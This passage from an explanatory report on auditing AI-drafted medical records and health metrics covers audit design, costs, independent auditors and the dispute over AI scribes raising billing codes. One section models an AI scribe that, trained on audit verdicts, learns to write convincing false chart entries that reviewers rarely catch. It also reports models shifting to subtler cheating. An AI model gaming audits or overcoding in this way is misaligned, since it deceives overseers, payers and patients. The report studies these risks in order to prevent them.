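To look for harm to patients, Shi used a 2013 rule that protected a stay from these audits if it crossed two midnights after the patient arrived. A patient who arrived at 1 am was less likely to reach a second midnight than one who arrived at 11 pm, so admitting the 1 am patient carried a higher risk of an audit. Shi compared the two groups in Florida before and after the rule. Hospitals became 0.7 percentage points less likely to admit patients who arrived after midnight and kept correspondingly more of them under observation, which counts as outpatient care. For patients of moderate severity, the chance of admission fell by as much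 as a quarter.

These patients were no more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days, but return visits are a rough measure of harm, and the Florida data did not include deaths. Shi also looked at deaths in Medicare claims and found no effect, though emergency visits are hard to identify in those records.

### Why repayment worked there

This is partly because an unnecessary admission costs the hospital money. Shi's appendix uses an estimate that Medicare pays about 1.55 times what a one-day stay costs, so a stay that costs $1,000 brings in $1,550. If an auditor takes back the payment, the hospital is $1,000 worse off than if it had never admitted the patient, so repayment acts as a penalty. Repayment only cancels the gain from a false pass, because a false pass costs the hospital almost nothing to produce.

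Even for one-day stays, auditors would have to take back more than 35% of payments to make the admissions unprofitable, yet hospitals cut back at a much lower audit rate. Many of the admissions they gave up were probably close calls or mistakes they had had little reason to examine. The timing supports this, because admissions took about two years to fall fully, whereas Shi cites studies in which spending dropped almost immediately after a crackdown on fraud. The results are therefore weak evidence that repayment would stop a hospital that knows it is gaming and profits from it.

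The recovery audits also checked whether patients had needed admission, not whether anyone had falsified quality data. *Biometric Tracking, Healthcare Provision, and Data Quality* (Bossuroy, Delavallade and Pons, 2019) addresses falsification more directly, with an experiment on biometric tracking in tuberculosis care in India. According to J-PAL's *On Track* (2020), the devices reduced overreporting of new cases by 20% and underreporting of interrupted treatment by 25%. The effect lasted. Here the deterrent was a second record that made false entries easier to detect.

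A payer can also reduce the gain from a false entry. *Time, incentives, and the integrity of frontline health data* (Khan and Mustafi, 2026) found that about 36% of the household visits that community health workers reported had never happened. The share was about 10% on Mondays and rose through the weekly reporting period. Paying a consistent amount per visit reduced false reporting.

### Weak enforcement in Kenya and India

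A large trial in Kenya shows that inspections can improve clinics even when the threat behind them is weak. Bedoya, Das and Dolinger (2022), in *Randomized Regulation*, grouped 1,348 health facilities into 273 local markets and randomly assigned some markets to a new inspection system. Government inspectors scored facilities against a safety checklist and could recommend improvements or closure. Three to eight months after the inspections ended, the researchers' own surveyors scored the facilities again. Those in inspected markets averaged 5.2 points (0.49 standard deviations) higher than the others, which averaged 35.5 out of 100.

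Closing a facility took an average of 70 days, although the rules allowed one day, and many closed facilities reopened without the licence they needed. Because of delays, only 6% of facilities completed the full cycle of three inspections. Yet licensed facilities, which the government seldom closed, improved the most. Bedoya and colleagues think competition for patients may explain this, but they also suggest that owners may have overestimated the risk of closure. If so, the deterrent could fade as owners learn how rarely the government acts. Facilities that had been in the programme longest showed no sign of such fading, though the programme lasted only 13 months.

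The largest gains were in buildings, equipment and medium-cost supplies, not in printed procedures, which clinics could have added quickly. But the researchers observed 19,178 consultations and found no significant change in infection-control practices that the checklist did not score. Before the programme, staff had followed hand-hygiene rules about 2% of the time. Each visit cost $165, a low price for better-equipped clinics, but the clinics' scores are poor evidence that staff treated patients more safely.

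An Indian programme with stricter penalties collapsed. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) describes how nurses at rural health centres in Rajasthan had to stamp a register three times a day with a tamper-proof clock. A local charity, Seva Mandir, collected the registers and counted absences. Under the rules, nurses who missed more than half of the monitored days in a month would lose pay, and they would be suspended if it happened a second time.

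The researchers also sent people on unannounced visits. At centres with a single nurse, these visitors found 59% of nurses present on monitored days in the first six months, compared with 30% at centres without monitoring. Over the next eight months, 43% were present in each group.

The official count of absences did not show this decline, because recorded absences did not rise. The registers listed more and more "exempt" days, supposedly for surveys or immunisation work in the villages, and more days with a broken clock. Some of the clocks looked as if someone had thrown them at a wall. Only the nurses' supervisors could check the exemptions, and they either granted false ones or failed to challenge them. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that health officials, under pressure from the nurses, found it less embarrassing to make the penalties meaningless than to ask for their repeal.

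A hospital could use SEP-1's exclusions in the same way once a payer starts penalizing false passes, so the auditor should track exclusions from the day the penalties begin. The people who approve exclusions and those who decide whether a penalty applies should have no stake in the score.

### Who pays when software does the gaming

Penalties affect the people who buy, tune and supply an AI scribe, and the tool changes only if they retrain it, alter its settings or stop using it for some tasks. Claims about how well this would work in hospitals rest on reasoning rather than trial results. The nearest evidence is Shi's finding that hospitals responded to audits partly by buying software.

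Shi quotes the vendor Experian's promise that its product would "prevent claim denials". A hospital can avoid denials by admitting fewer patients who don't need admission, or merely by writing better justifications for admitting them. Admissions fell, so hospitals did not respond only by improving their justifications. A sepsis auditor would need similar evidence that care had changed, such as drug-cabinet logs showing earlier antibiotics.

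A fine on the hospital can also leave the manager who chose the scribe unpunished. If she earned a $20,000 bonus for the sepsis score and keeps it after the audit, she profits from the false passes while the hospital pays. Holding back the bonus until the audit is finished would give her a reason to check the tool.

The vendor may be the best target, since one change to its product reaches every customer. Under an ordinary audit, though, the hospital repays the insurer and the vendor keeps its fee. Hospitals can change this with a contract that requires the vendor to pay a share of any repayment.

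A vendor is also much easier to catch than a hospital. CMS randomly selects each hospital for audit about once in 15 years, so a single hospital can reasonably hope to escape notice. A vendor with 300 hospital customers should expect CMS to select about 20 of them every year and review 640 charts, at 32 per hospital. If a flaw in the product creates a false pass in 1% of charts and reviewers recognise 80% of these, the chance that they find at least one is over 99%, compared with 23% in a single hospital's 32 charts. Auditors can use this advantage only if they record which product drafted each false entry and pool their findings.

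In Becker's model, an offender weighs the gain from an offense against the risk of punishment, but a hospital may not know that its AI scribe records infections late. If the payer punishes only deliberate gaming, the hospital is safer not finding out. If the hospital owes the same amount whether or not the error was deliberate, it has a reason to test the scribe before installing it, but it also pays for errors that no reasonable test would have found. A fair compromise would be to require repayment for every error and add a penalty when the hospital skipped agreed tests or ignored an earlier warning.

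### Training a tool to pass the audit

Suppose a vendor responds to poor audit results by training its AI scribe on the findings. The model gains one point for each entry that passes review and loses three for each false entry that reviewers catch. Some false entries are crude, such as a start time that contradicts the nurse's note. Others fit the rest of the chart so well that reviewers catch only one in ten.

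| What the model writes | Chance of being caught | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| A crude false entry that produces a pass | 80% | 1 − 2.4 = −1.4 |
| A convincing false entry that produces a pass | 10% | 1 − 0.3 = +0.7 |
| A truthful entry that leaves the case a failure | 0% | 0 |

Training would remove the crude entries and encourage the convincing ones. If 12% of passes were false at first, all because of crude entries, reviewers would reject 9.6% of passes. If convincing entries then replaced the crude ones one for one, reviewers would reject 1.2%. The audit would show an eightfold improvement, although just as many patients would have missed the treatment. This could happen without anyone at the vendor intending it. Kouremetis's models made a similar shift when told not to cheat.

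The penalty therefore has to deter the false entries that reviewers are least likely to catch, so in this example it would have to exceed ten points. But if the penalty were raised to 20 points and reviewers wrongly rejected 5% of genuine passes, the model would gain nothing on average by recording good care accurately.

It is safer to make convincing false entries easier to catch. Auditors can check a scribe's sentence about when the antibiotics started against the pump's log, which the scribe can't change. The vendor can also repair the tool without training it on reviewers' verdicts, for instance by stopping it from drafting the sentence that caused the false passes. The auditor should then test the repaired tool with evidence that wasn't used in the repair. If chart reviewers reject only 1.2% of passes, but bedside observers find that a tenth of the recorded reassessments never happened,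 the tool has become better at satisfying chart reviewers than at recording care.

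## Who should audit, what it costs and how to divide a budget

Auditors respond to incentives too. If a hospital group hires and pays the firm that rereads its sepsis charts, and decides whether to renew the contract, the firm has a good reason to find few false passes. Its reviewers can do this without lying, by giving the group the benefit of the doubt in every close case.

### Who appoints, pays and dismisses the auditor

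An auditor's independence depends mostly on who can appoint them, set their fee, decide which hospital they visit and dismiss them. Hospitals often keep some of these powers, and the insurer UnitedHealth paid for the review of its own home visits. In the national survey of US hospital patients (HCAHPS), a hospital can hire an approved vendor or, with CMS's permission, collect the answers itself, according to CMS's *OMB Supporting Statement*. CMS's *HCAHPS Minimum Business Requirements* (2025) still sets conditions for hospitals that collect their own answers.

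A firm that earns more from installing AI scribes than from auditing them will be reluctant to upset the vendor. An auditor also shouldn't read charts with the audited vendor's software, because the vendor could see which charts the auditor opened, and the software could miss the same errors as the system being audited.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best test of these arrangements comes from Indian factories. Highly polluting plants in the state of Gujarat must have a private firm measure their emissions three times a year and report to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a system whose written rules seemed strict. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could revoke a firm's certificate for inaccurate reports.

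But the plants chose and paid their auditors, who competed fiercely on price. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors therefore can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

For 2009 and 2010, the researchers and the regulator changed the rules for a random half of 473 plants:

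- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, typically ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

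Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, and 73% of their readings fell just below it. Back-checks at the same group of plants found 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old rules falsely showed compliance, and the new rules cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come merely from hiring more honest firms.

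The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator. Some false reporting continued. Under the new rules, 39% of the auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the treated half got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped, but that comparison was not randomised. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Without back-checks, for example, an auditor could take the higher fee without reporting accurately. Gujarat has since adopted part of the package statewide. Since 2015, software has assigned auditors at random and plants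 have paid a fixed fee, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

Nobody has tested these rules on auditors who check AI-written medical records. But these auditors face the same incentive, because a hospital wants its score confirmed, just as a factory wants a reading below the limit, and either can hire a different auditor. Back-checks should work better in hospitals in one respect, since a frozen chart is the same at the second reading, while a factory's emissions can change in ten days. But chart reviewers can honestly disagree about when sepsis began, so a mismatch is weaker evidence of a bad auditor.

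The hypothetical group could copy most of the design. Its insurer would hold the audit money, pick one of several approved firms by lottery and have another firm reread a fifth of the charts as a back-check. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books, and an auditor would probably need time to learn a hospital's record system too. The insurer should base the first firm's pay on how closely its findings match the back-checks rather than on how many errors it finds. Medicare's recovery firms kept a share of the money they reclaimed, which gives a reviewer a reason to reject close cases.

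### Independent auditors who don't do the work

Separating the auditor from the hospital doesn't guarantee an audit. In Benin, a performance-based financing pilot that began in 2012 paid clinics and hospitals bonuses for the services they provided. A unit in the health ministry hired community organisations unconnected to the clinics to trace patients and make unannounced visits.

Antony, Bertone and Barthes (2017), in *Exploring implementation practices in results-based financing*, report that the unannounced visits never took place and that nobody analysed the patients' satisfaction answers. The community organisations received a lump sum however many patients they traced, and they did not answer to the agency that was supposed to supervise them. Antony and colleagues all worked on the pilot for that agency, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the pilot's failures, though they may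 have been more willing to blame the community organisations than the agency.

The pilot chose its hospital assessors more sensibly. Some district health officials worked in the local hospital, so five staff members from another district's hospital, chosen at random, scored its quality instead.

### What each check costs

CMS's 2025 *Supporting Statement* estimates that a hospital needs an hour to read a sepsis chart, which costs $55.38 including overheads. At that rate, an audit that uses two separate readers, and a third for one chart in ten, costs about $116 a chart. A firm that offers the same work for $40 a chart is probably not reading every page, as in Gujarat.

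Survey prices vary more. CMS allows about $4,200 a year per hospital for the patient survey, or $14 for each of the 300 completed forms hospitals aim for. A commissioned estimate from 2005 was about the same, so CMS's figure may be badly out of date. In *H-CAHPS Pricing*, the vendor Fields Healthcare Research lists prices of $900 to $1,650 a month, or $36 to $66 per form.

Kaohsiung's covert observers cost 30 cents per hand-hygiene observation, but watching whole visits takes far longer. Suppose a four-hour shift needs another two hours for training and for comparing the observer's record with the notes. At CMS's hourly rate, those six hours cost about $330. If the observer sees four visits per shift, each visit costs about $80 to audit. If a sepsis case occurs once every three shifts, each case costs about $1,000.

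An undercover visit might also take about six hours and cost about $330: three hours for travel, the appointment and the checklist, one for the actor's share of training, and two for setting up the record, scoring the visit and removing the case. These two figures are planning estimates, and a group should replace them with its own after the first few months.

Performance-based financing shows what checking can cost across a whole programme. The Zambian, Argentine and 2011 Burundian figures come from Grover and colleagues, and the others from Antony and colleagues.

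| Programme | What the figure covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Benin, 2013–14 | All checks | 50 cents per dollar of bonus |
| Burundi, pilot | All checks | 25–30% of the budget |
| Burundi, national scheme | All checks | 16% of total costs |
| Burundi, 2011 | Outside counter-checks only | 1% of spending |
| Argentina | Verification | About 10% of the maximum bonus |
| Zambia, 2012–14 | One outside check after two years | 1.5% of $15 million |

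The denominators differ, so the figures in the table are only roughly comparable. *Cost–effectiveness of results-based financing, Zambia* reports that about half of the money in Zambia went on bonuses and matching grants, and that the outside check cost about three cents per dollar of those payments. Benin spent about 30 cents per dollar on tracing patients alone.

Benin's checks also took up 67% of district agency staff's hours, which left little time for helping clinics improve, and clinics waited up to eight months for their bonuses. In a separate Belgian-run programme there, health workers checked each other. *Performance-Based Financing to Strengthen the Health System in Benin* lists €106,714 a year for this peer review and €28,965 for counter-checks by patients' groups, in an area of 1.76 million people. Together that is about 8 euro cents a head, compared with roughly 40 US cents in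 the other pilot, though the Belgian figure excludes the cost of technical advisers, which the programme counted separately.

### What hospitals and patients pay

The audit budget leaves out the audited hospital's own costs, which can be larger. Johns Hopkins Hospital reported 162 quality metrics in 2018, which took about 108,000 staff hours and cost $5.6 million in 2022 dollars, including vendors' fees, according to *The Volume and Cost of Quality Metric Reporting* (2023). Each metric that staff scored by reading charts cost about $34,000 a year, and each fully electronic one about $1,900.

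Metrics calculated from insurance claims were the most expensive, at about $38,000 each. CMS counts them as no extra work for hospitals because it already has the claims. An auditor who expects using claims to cost nothing should therefore ask how much the hospital will spend checking and contesting the results.

Small hospitals have fewer people to share this work. In testimony to the US Senate's budget committee, DiGiorgio cited an estimate that a 161-bed hospital needs 4.6 full-time employees for quality reporting. Using each chart for several purposes can limit the burden. *How to limit the burden of data collection for Quality Indicators* describes four French hospital indicators scored from the same small sample of records, which was hardly larger than one indicator would have needed.

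Audits also take patients' time and privacy. CMS values patients' time at $25.63 an hour, so a ten-minute phone call from an auditor costs a patient about $4. The loss of privacy is harder to price. Two or three strangers may read everything in a patient's chart, including things she told only her doctor. The auditor should open only the records in the sample, keep a log of who read them and publish the number of patients affected. Patients should also be able to refuse an observer, as they can refuse a student.

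### The audit channels compared

The costs below use the estimates above. The cost for outside records assumes a $25,000 data link covering 10,000 visits, and the cost for planted charts assumes two hours of writing and checking.

| Channel | Cost per case | Delay | Gaming it detects | What it misses | How easily staff or software recognise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random chart audit | $116 | One to three months | Passes that the record contradicts; wrongly excluded patients | False sentences that fit the rest of the chart | Not at all until the auditor requests the records |
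| Outside records | About $2.50 | Minutes to over a year | Scores that rise without the expected change in care | Single false entries; harm outside the chosen data | Hardly, since the data flow anyway |
| Patient survey | $36–66 | Two to four months | Advice or explanations that patients never received | Technical care; patients too ill to remember | Easily if the hospital sends the forms |
| Covert observation | $80 a visit, $1,000 a sepsis case | Days | Examinations that exist only in the note | Rare events; unspoken reasoning | More easily the longer an observer stays |
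| Undercover patient | $330 | Days to weeks | Invented entries and skipped steps | Illnesses an actor can't fake | Seldom by doctors; an empty past record may alert software |
| Planted chart | $110 | Days | Coding or scoring that bends towards the reward | Everything at the bedside | Possibly by advanced AI models |

Cost per case is a poor guide on its own. Outside records cost very little per visit, but they can't identify individual false passes, which an expensive covert observer sometimes can.

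### Dividing $120,000

Suppose the hypothetical group and its insurer agree to spend $120,000 a year on audits. The insurer pays the group $500 for each of 3,600 recorded passes, or $1.8 million in total. The audits therefore cost just under seven cents per dollar of bonus, compared with 50 cents in Benin and three cents in Zambia.

The largest share, $43,000, pays for the 370-chart random audit. The group should repeat it every year, even after a good result. Another $10,000 pays for 50 charts with known answers, at an assumed $200 each, to measure the reviewers' mistakes. A firm that does well on them can also show the results to a sceptical hospital.

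The budget allots $25,000 to the drug-cabinet logs and $16,000 to covert observation. The $16,000 covers 48 shifts and about 192 emergency visits of all kinds, slightly more than Berdahl and colleagues analysed. The insurer, not the group, should draw the departments and dates.

The remaining $26,000 is a reserve for following up suspicious results, and would pay for reviewing about 220 more charts. Without it, an auditor who finds a problem late in the year would have to ask for more money, and the group could stop the investigation by refusing. The insurer should hold the reserve and carry over whatever is left, so that nobody feels obliged to spend it before the year ends.

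A group without a usable drug-cabinet log should spend that $25,000 on observation or a patient survey, because reviewing another 200 charts would miss the same kinds of problems as reviewing the first 370.

### A small clinic and a national payer

A clinic with three doctors might afford $3,000 a year, an eighth of the price of the data link alone, so it should pool its money with other clinics. If 40 clinics contribute $3,000 each, they have the same $120,000 as the hospital group but should spend it differently.

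| Item | Hospital group | Pool of 40 clinics | National payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random charts | $43,000 (370 charts) | $23,000 (400 shorter charts) | $3.5 million (30,000 charts) |
| Checks on the reviewers | $10,000 | $5,000 | $0.7 million |
| Outside data | $25,000 | $25,000 | $1.0 million |
| Covert checks | $16,000 (48 shifts) | $40,000 (120 undercover visits) | $1.5 million (4,500 shifts) |
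| Reserve | $26,000 | $27,000 | $3.3 million |
| Total | $120,000 | $120,000 | $10 million |

Undercover patients get the largest share of the clinic budget because actors can present most of the problems that clinics see, while an outside observer would stand out in a three-doctor practice. The chart figure assumes that a clinic note takes half as long to read as a sepsis chart. Each clinic gets only ten charts and three undercover visits, too few to rank it against the others. If a tenth of a clinic's entries were false, ten charts would still have a 65% chance of including at least one false entry. Auditors can pool the results to estimate an error rate for all the clinics together, or for those that use the same AI scribe.

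A $10 million budget is realistic for a national payer. CMS spends about that much each year on contracts for validation and quality reporting, which also cover data systems and technical support. Hospitals spend far more on producing the data, and CMS estimates that SEP-1 alone costs them $67.6 million a year.

The payer could read ten charts at each of 3,000 hospitals, so that no hospital could count on going 15 years without an audit. Ten charts are too few to reveal much about one hospital, but a vendor with 300 hospital customers would have 3,000 charts in the sample, enough to estimate its error rate to within one or two percentage points. The reserve would then pay for reviewing 150 charts at each of about 190 hospitals that looked suspicious. Assigning hospitals to audit firms at random is also more useful at this scale. If the payer splits the 3,000 hospitals among ten firms by lottery,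 each firm gets a similar mix, so a firm that finds half as many false passes as the others should be checked too.

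## What to do when an audit and the reported metric disagree

The hypothetical group published a sepsis score of 90%, but the audit of 370 charts found a score of about 80%. The group's managers will probably blame the auditor, while the insurer that pays for each pass may suspect cheating. The auditor should test six explanations in this order: chance, different definitions, reviewer error, a change in the mix of patients, better recording of real conditions, and gaming.

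The check for gaming comes last because the other checks take less work and a false accusation does lasting harm. Gaming isn't necessarily the least likely explanation. Several explanations can be true at once, so the auditor should work out how much of the gap each one accounts for instead of stopping at the first that fits.

### Telling the explanations apart

| Explanations to separate | Evidence to collect | Points to the first | Points to the second |
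|---|---|---|---|
| Chance or differing definitions | A fresh random sample | The gap shrinks or disappears | The gap stays about the same |
| Differing definitions or reviewer error | Disputed charts, rescored under each side's written rules | Each verdict follows from that side's rules | The reviewers broke their own rules |
| Reviewer error or changed patients | A blind rereading of charts from both years | Second readers overturn many verdicts | The verdicts hold, but patients' ages and first test results differ |
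| Changed patients or better recording | Ages, first blood pressures and first laboratory results | These shifted along with the codes | These stayed the same while the codes rose |
| Better recording or gaming | Recordings, device logs and raw results | They support the new entries | They contradict the new entries, mostly in the direction that pays |

In the group's case, the 95% interval around the audited score runs from about 75% to 84%, so chance can't explain the published 90%. Suppose the auditor then finds that 4 of the 18 rejected passes are genuine under the manual in force at the time. A senior panel rereads the other 14, mixed with charts that the first reviewers upheld, and restores 3. The remaining 11 would still mean about 220 false passes across the group and a score of about 83%.

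A difference in patients can't explain a gap between the audit and the reported metric, because the hospital and the auditor scored the same cases. Checking for such a difference matters when someone compares two years or two hospitals.

Better recording and gaming are the hardest pair to tell apart, partly because a tool that isn't gaming the metric also makes mistakes. In a trial of two AI scribes, both continued to produce clinically significant inaccuracies (Cheng, 2026, *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*). But random mistakes should lower a score about as often as they raise it. Suppose an audit randomly samples 20 cases in which the scribe's start time for sepsis contradicts the raw entries, and the scribe's time is too late in 17. If early and late errors were equally likely, 17 or more would be late only about 0.1% of the time.

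A pattern like this counts as gaming even if nobody intended it. A scribe that records only the doctor's consultation could easily produce this pattern, because it misses what the family told the triage nurse earlier.

### AI scribes and the price of a visit

The largest current dispute of this kind is over coding intensity. American doctors bill office visits at up to five levels, and insurers pay more for higher levels. Hospitals also earn more from admissions with complications.

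Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI Current Use and Potential Impact* (2026) describes a January 2026 workshop attended by health systems, insurers, technology companies and federal agencies. According to Axios, insurers and providers in the institute's working group agreed that coding intensity had risen, particularly in 2025.

The cause is disputed. One explanation is that doctors used to leave things out of their notes and bill too little, and AI scribes have corrected this. Another is that scribes and coding tools now make patients look sicker, or visits more complicated, than they are. Nearly everyone who has published evidence has a stake in the answer.

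Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* covers six large health systems that had announced their use of AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of new-patient visits billed at the top two levels rose by 12 to 20 percentage points. The rise for established patients was 7 to 12 points.

This design can't isolate the effect of scribes. It has no comparison group, the six systems adopted scribes at different times, and much of the period was before scribes were common. The billing rules also changed in 2021, basing the level of a visit more on the difficulty of the doctor's decisions or the time spent, and less on the recorded history and examination.

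An earlier analysis by Trilliant Health suggests how much of the rise at the six systems might have happened anyway. In physician offices generally, the second-highest code for established patients rose from 38.5% to 45.0% of visits between 2018 and 2023. That increase is close to the smallest among the six systems, even though it leaves out the highest code and the final year.

Trilliant Health favours the undercoding explanation and argues that fraud would have required a conspiracy among the tools' suppliers or among doctors in unrelated systems. But overcoding can raise billing at many hospitals at once without a conspiracy, if each hospital picks the scribe that brings in the most revenue.

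The company's research chief, Allison Oakes, says in Healthcare Innovation's *What's the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?* that the company sells market data and that its main customers are generally hospitals and health systems. She also concedes that there is no hard evidence yet for either explanation.

*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger design. The study covers 1,565 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) between January 2023 and April 2025, of whom 698 adopted an AI scribe. It measures output in relative value units (RVUs), the scale Medicare uses to price doctors' services, and compares the change among adopters with the change among other physicians over the same weeks.

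Adopters billed 1.81 more RVUs a week (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 2.75), worth about $3,044 a year for each physician at Medicare rates. The two groups had followed similar trends before adoption. But physicians chose whether and when to use the tool, so adopters may have differed in ways the data don't capture.

UCSF reports 5.8% more RVUs and 2.8% more visits, so roughly half the RVU gain came from seeing more patients and half from billing more per visit. The increase in visits is plausible, since *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*, a review, cites a multisite study in which scribes added about one visit every two weeks. Holmgren and colleagues can't tell whether the higher billing per visit came from doctors doing more, recording their work more fully or exaggerating it.

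Insurers denied adopters' claims no more often than other physicians' claims. UCSF takes this as a sign that the notes met insurers' standards. It is weak evidence that the notes were accurate, because insurers check claims against those same notes.

The research team works for the institution that bought the scribes and collects the extra revenue, and a private gift paid for part of the work. Even so, its estimate is lower than several others. *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) reports that one health system gained $1,004 per provider a month, about four times the team's estimate. The scribe company Abridge reports an 11% rise in physicians' RVUs at Riverside Health in Virginia. *Policy brief* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025) cites that rise as a sign that vendors increasingly market scribes as a way to increase revenue.

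### Anaemia after childbirth

The insurers' case relies heavily on a diagnosis that hospitals give to women who lose a lot of blood in childbirth. In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) used claims from Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers to compare hospitals where use of this diagnosis code had grown by more than 30% with the rest. They used transfusions as a check, because severe cases often need one.

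| Share of maternity admissions | April–June 2022 | January–March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| High-growth hospitals: anaemia code | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| High-growth hospitals: transfusion | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals: anaemia code | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Other hospitals: transfusion | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Wennberg and colleagues call the transfusion rates relatively flat, but at the high-growth hospitals they rose by half, while anaemia codes tripled. For every 100 admissions, these hospitals recorded about eight more anaemia codes and fewer than one more transfusion.

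Some of the increase could be real cases that the high-growth hospitals had been missing, since they began at about half the others' rate. Mild anaemia also often needs iron instead of blood, so recording it properly would raise the number of codes without raising transfusions. Better recording doesn't easily explain why these hospitals reached 12.3%, well above the others, though choosing hospitals for their growth exaggerates the contrast.

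An insurer's chart audit provides more direct evidence. At one hospital system, the share of maternity admissions with the anaemia code had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% in two years, and fewer than 20% of the audited cases met the clinical criteria. If those cases were typical, at most 4.7% of admissions had both the code and genuine anaemia (0.20 × 23.5%), so most of the increase was overcoding. The system may also have missed some real cases earlier, since the share with both could still have risen.

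The audited system was one of the largest outliers in the country, so its error rate can't be generalized to other hospitals. The insurer also used its own obstetrician, and Wennberg and colleagues don't report the number of charts or indicate whether the reviewers were blinded.

The evidence linking AI to the overcoding is weaker than the evidence of overcoding itself, because it is based on timing. Wennberg and colleagues did not compare hospitals by when they adopted an AI tool. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective* notes that not every hospital's documentation team reviews maternity cases, and that those that do often record this kind of anaemia. A hospital that started reviewing maternity cases could therefore have the same jump without using any AI.

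Blue Cross insurers pay these bills, so they gain if the public blames overcoding. Their association has since estimated that the growth in complex coding cost its members about $942 million over two years (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). Razia Hashmi, one of the association's vice presidents, acknowledged that some of the growth may be correct coding but thought upcoding was more likely (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*).

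The American Hospital Association, which represents hospitals and so has the opposite interest, attributes the growth in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) to an ageing population, simpler cases moving out of hospital, new coding guidelines and more accurate coding. Sicker patients are a reasonable explanation for a slow rise everywhere, but a poor one for a tripling at some hospitals while others barely changed, unless the patients also changed at the hospitals where the tripling occurred.

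The American Hospital Association also accuses insurers of describing their members as sicker when Medicare pays by diagnosis, and an audit lends this some support. HHS OIG audited Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Alabama and found that records did not support the selected high-risk diagnoses in 247 of 271 sampled cases, each covering one member for one year.

### Evidence that would settle it

A national study should soon show whether adopting a scribe changes billing. Researchers at the University of Minnesota are using Medicare claims to compare clinicians before and after their health systems adopted scribes (McDill, 2026, *New research study will provide the first rigorous, nationwide evidence*). They are measuring the number of patients seen, coding intensity and spending. The National Institute for Health Care Management Foundation supports the study, which the researchers expect to finish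 in December 2026.

If coding rises in each health system when it adopts a scribe, and the adoption dates differ, neither the 2021 rule change nor an ageing population will explain the increase well. But claims contain only what the doctor billed, so the study could show that scribes raise billing without showing whether the higher bills are correct.

Laboratory data would settle most of the question for anaemia. An auditor could take haemoglobin results straight from the laboratory's system and count the women whose levels fell below a fixed threshold after giving birth in 2022 and in 2025. If about 12% did in both years, the high-growth hospitals had been missing real cases. If only 5% did, those hospitals are now overcoding. The auditor should also count how many women had the test, since more testing finds more anaemia. Transfusion records can confirm only the severe cases.

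For office visits, the best evidence is a recording made before anyone writes the note. Rereading the notes isn't enough, because the notes are what the two sides disagree about. A hospital could record 800 visits with the patients' consent and, in a randomly chosen half, hide the scribe's draft so that the doctor writes the note alone. Expert coders would then set the level of every visit from the recording, without knowing who wrote the note or what the doctor billed. The results might look like this:

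| Who drafted the note | Billed at a high level | High level according to the recording |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 50% | 58% |
| AI scribe | 65% | 58% |

In this invented example, the scribe raises high-level billing by 15 points. Eight of those points correct old undercoding and seven are new overcoding, so both sides would be partly right. The coders also need a log of any work the doctor did outside the room, such as reading old test results, because that work can justify a higher level but isn't in the recording.

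Older evidence counts somewhat against the undercoding explanation. Weiner and colleagues checked doctors' notes against secret recordings and found that the notes supported a billing level that was too high far more often than one that was too low, though those doctors were on salaries.

### Responding to a confirmed gap

A false number needs correcting whether it came from fraud, a bad template or a misunderstanding, so most of the response doesn't depend on proving intent.

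1. Preserve the evidence. This step begins as soon as a gap appears, before the six checks. The auditor saves every version of the charts, the scribe's drafts, the access logs and the tool's version, prompt and settings, and asks the hospital to pause the routine deletion of recordings. The people who run the tool should hear of the problem only afterwards, because even an innocent update could erase the fault.
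2. Widen the sample. The auditor draws fresh random cases from other months and departments and, where possible, from other hospitals with the same product. The reserve in the audit budget pays for this.
3. Correct the published figure. The group replaces its 90% with the audited score and its range, in the same place and with the reason. It should also recalculate earlier years by the same rules, or the correction will look like a sudden collapse in care. If the two sides had merely used different definitions, an explanatory note is enough.
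4. Suspend or reconfigure the tool. The hospital should make the smallest change that removes the fault, since scribes also seem to ease burnout, and switching off a sepsis alert could delay treatment. Dai and colleagues recommend disabling automatic acceptance, so that a clinician has to review each diagnosis and billing item. Changing half of the wards first would show whether the score falls only there.
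5. Tell payers and patients. Payers need the estimated number of false cases and the method behind it. US providers generally have 60 days to return a Medicare overpayment once they have identified it, so lawyers should be involved early. Patients need to know about any false entry that could affect their treatment or their bill. Higher codes can cost people on high-deductible plans money directly, as an insurance analyst notes in TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity, reimbursement*.
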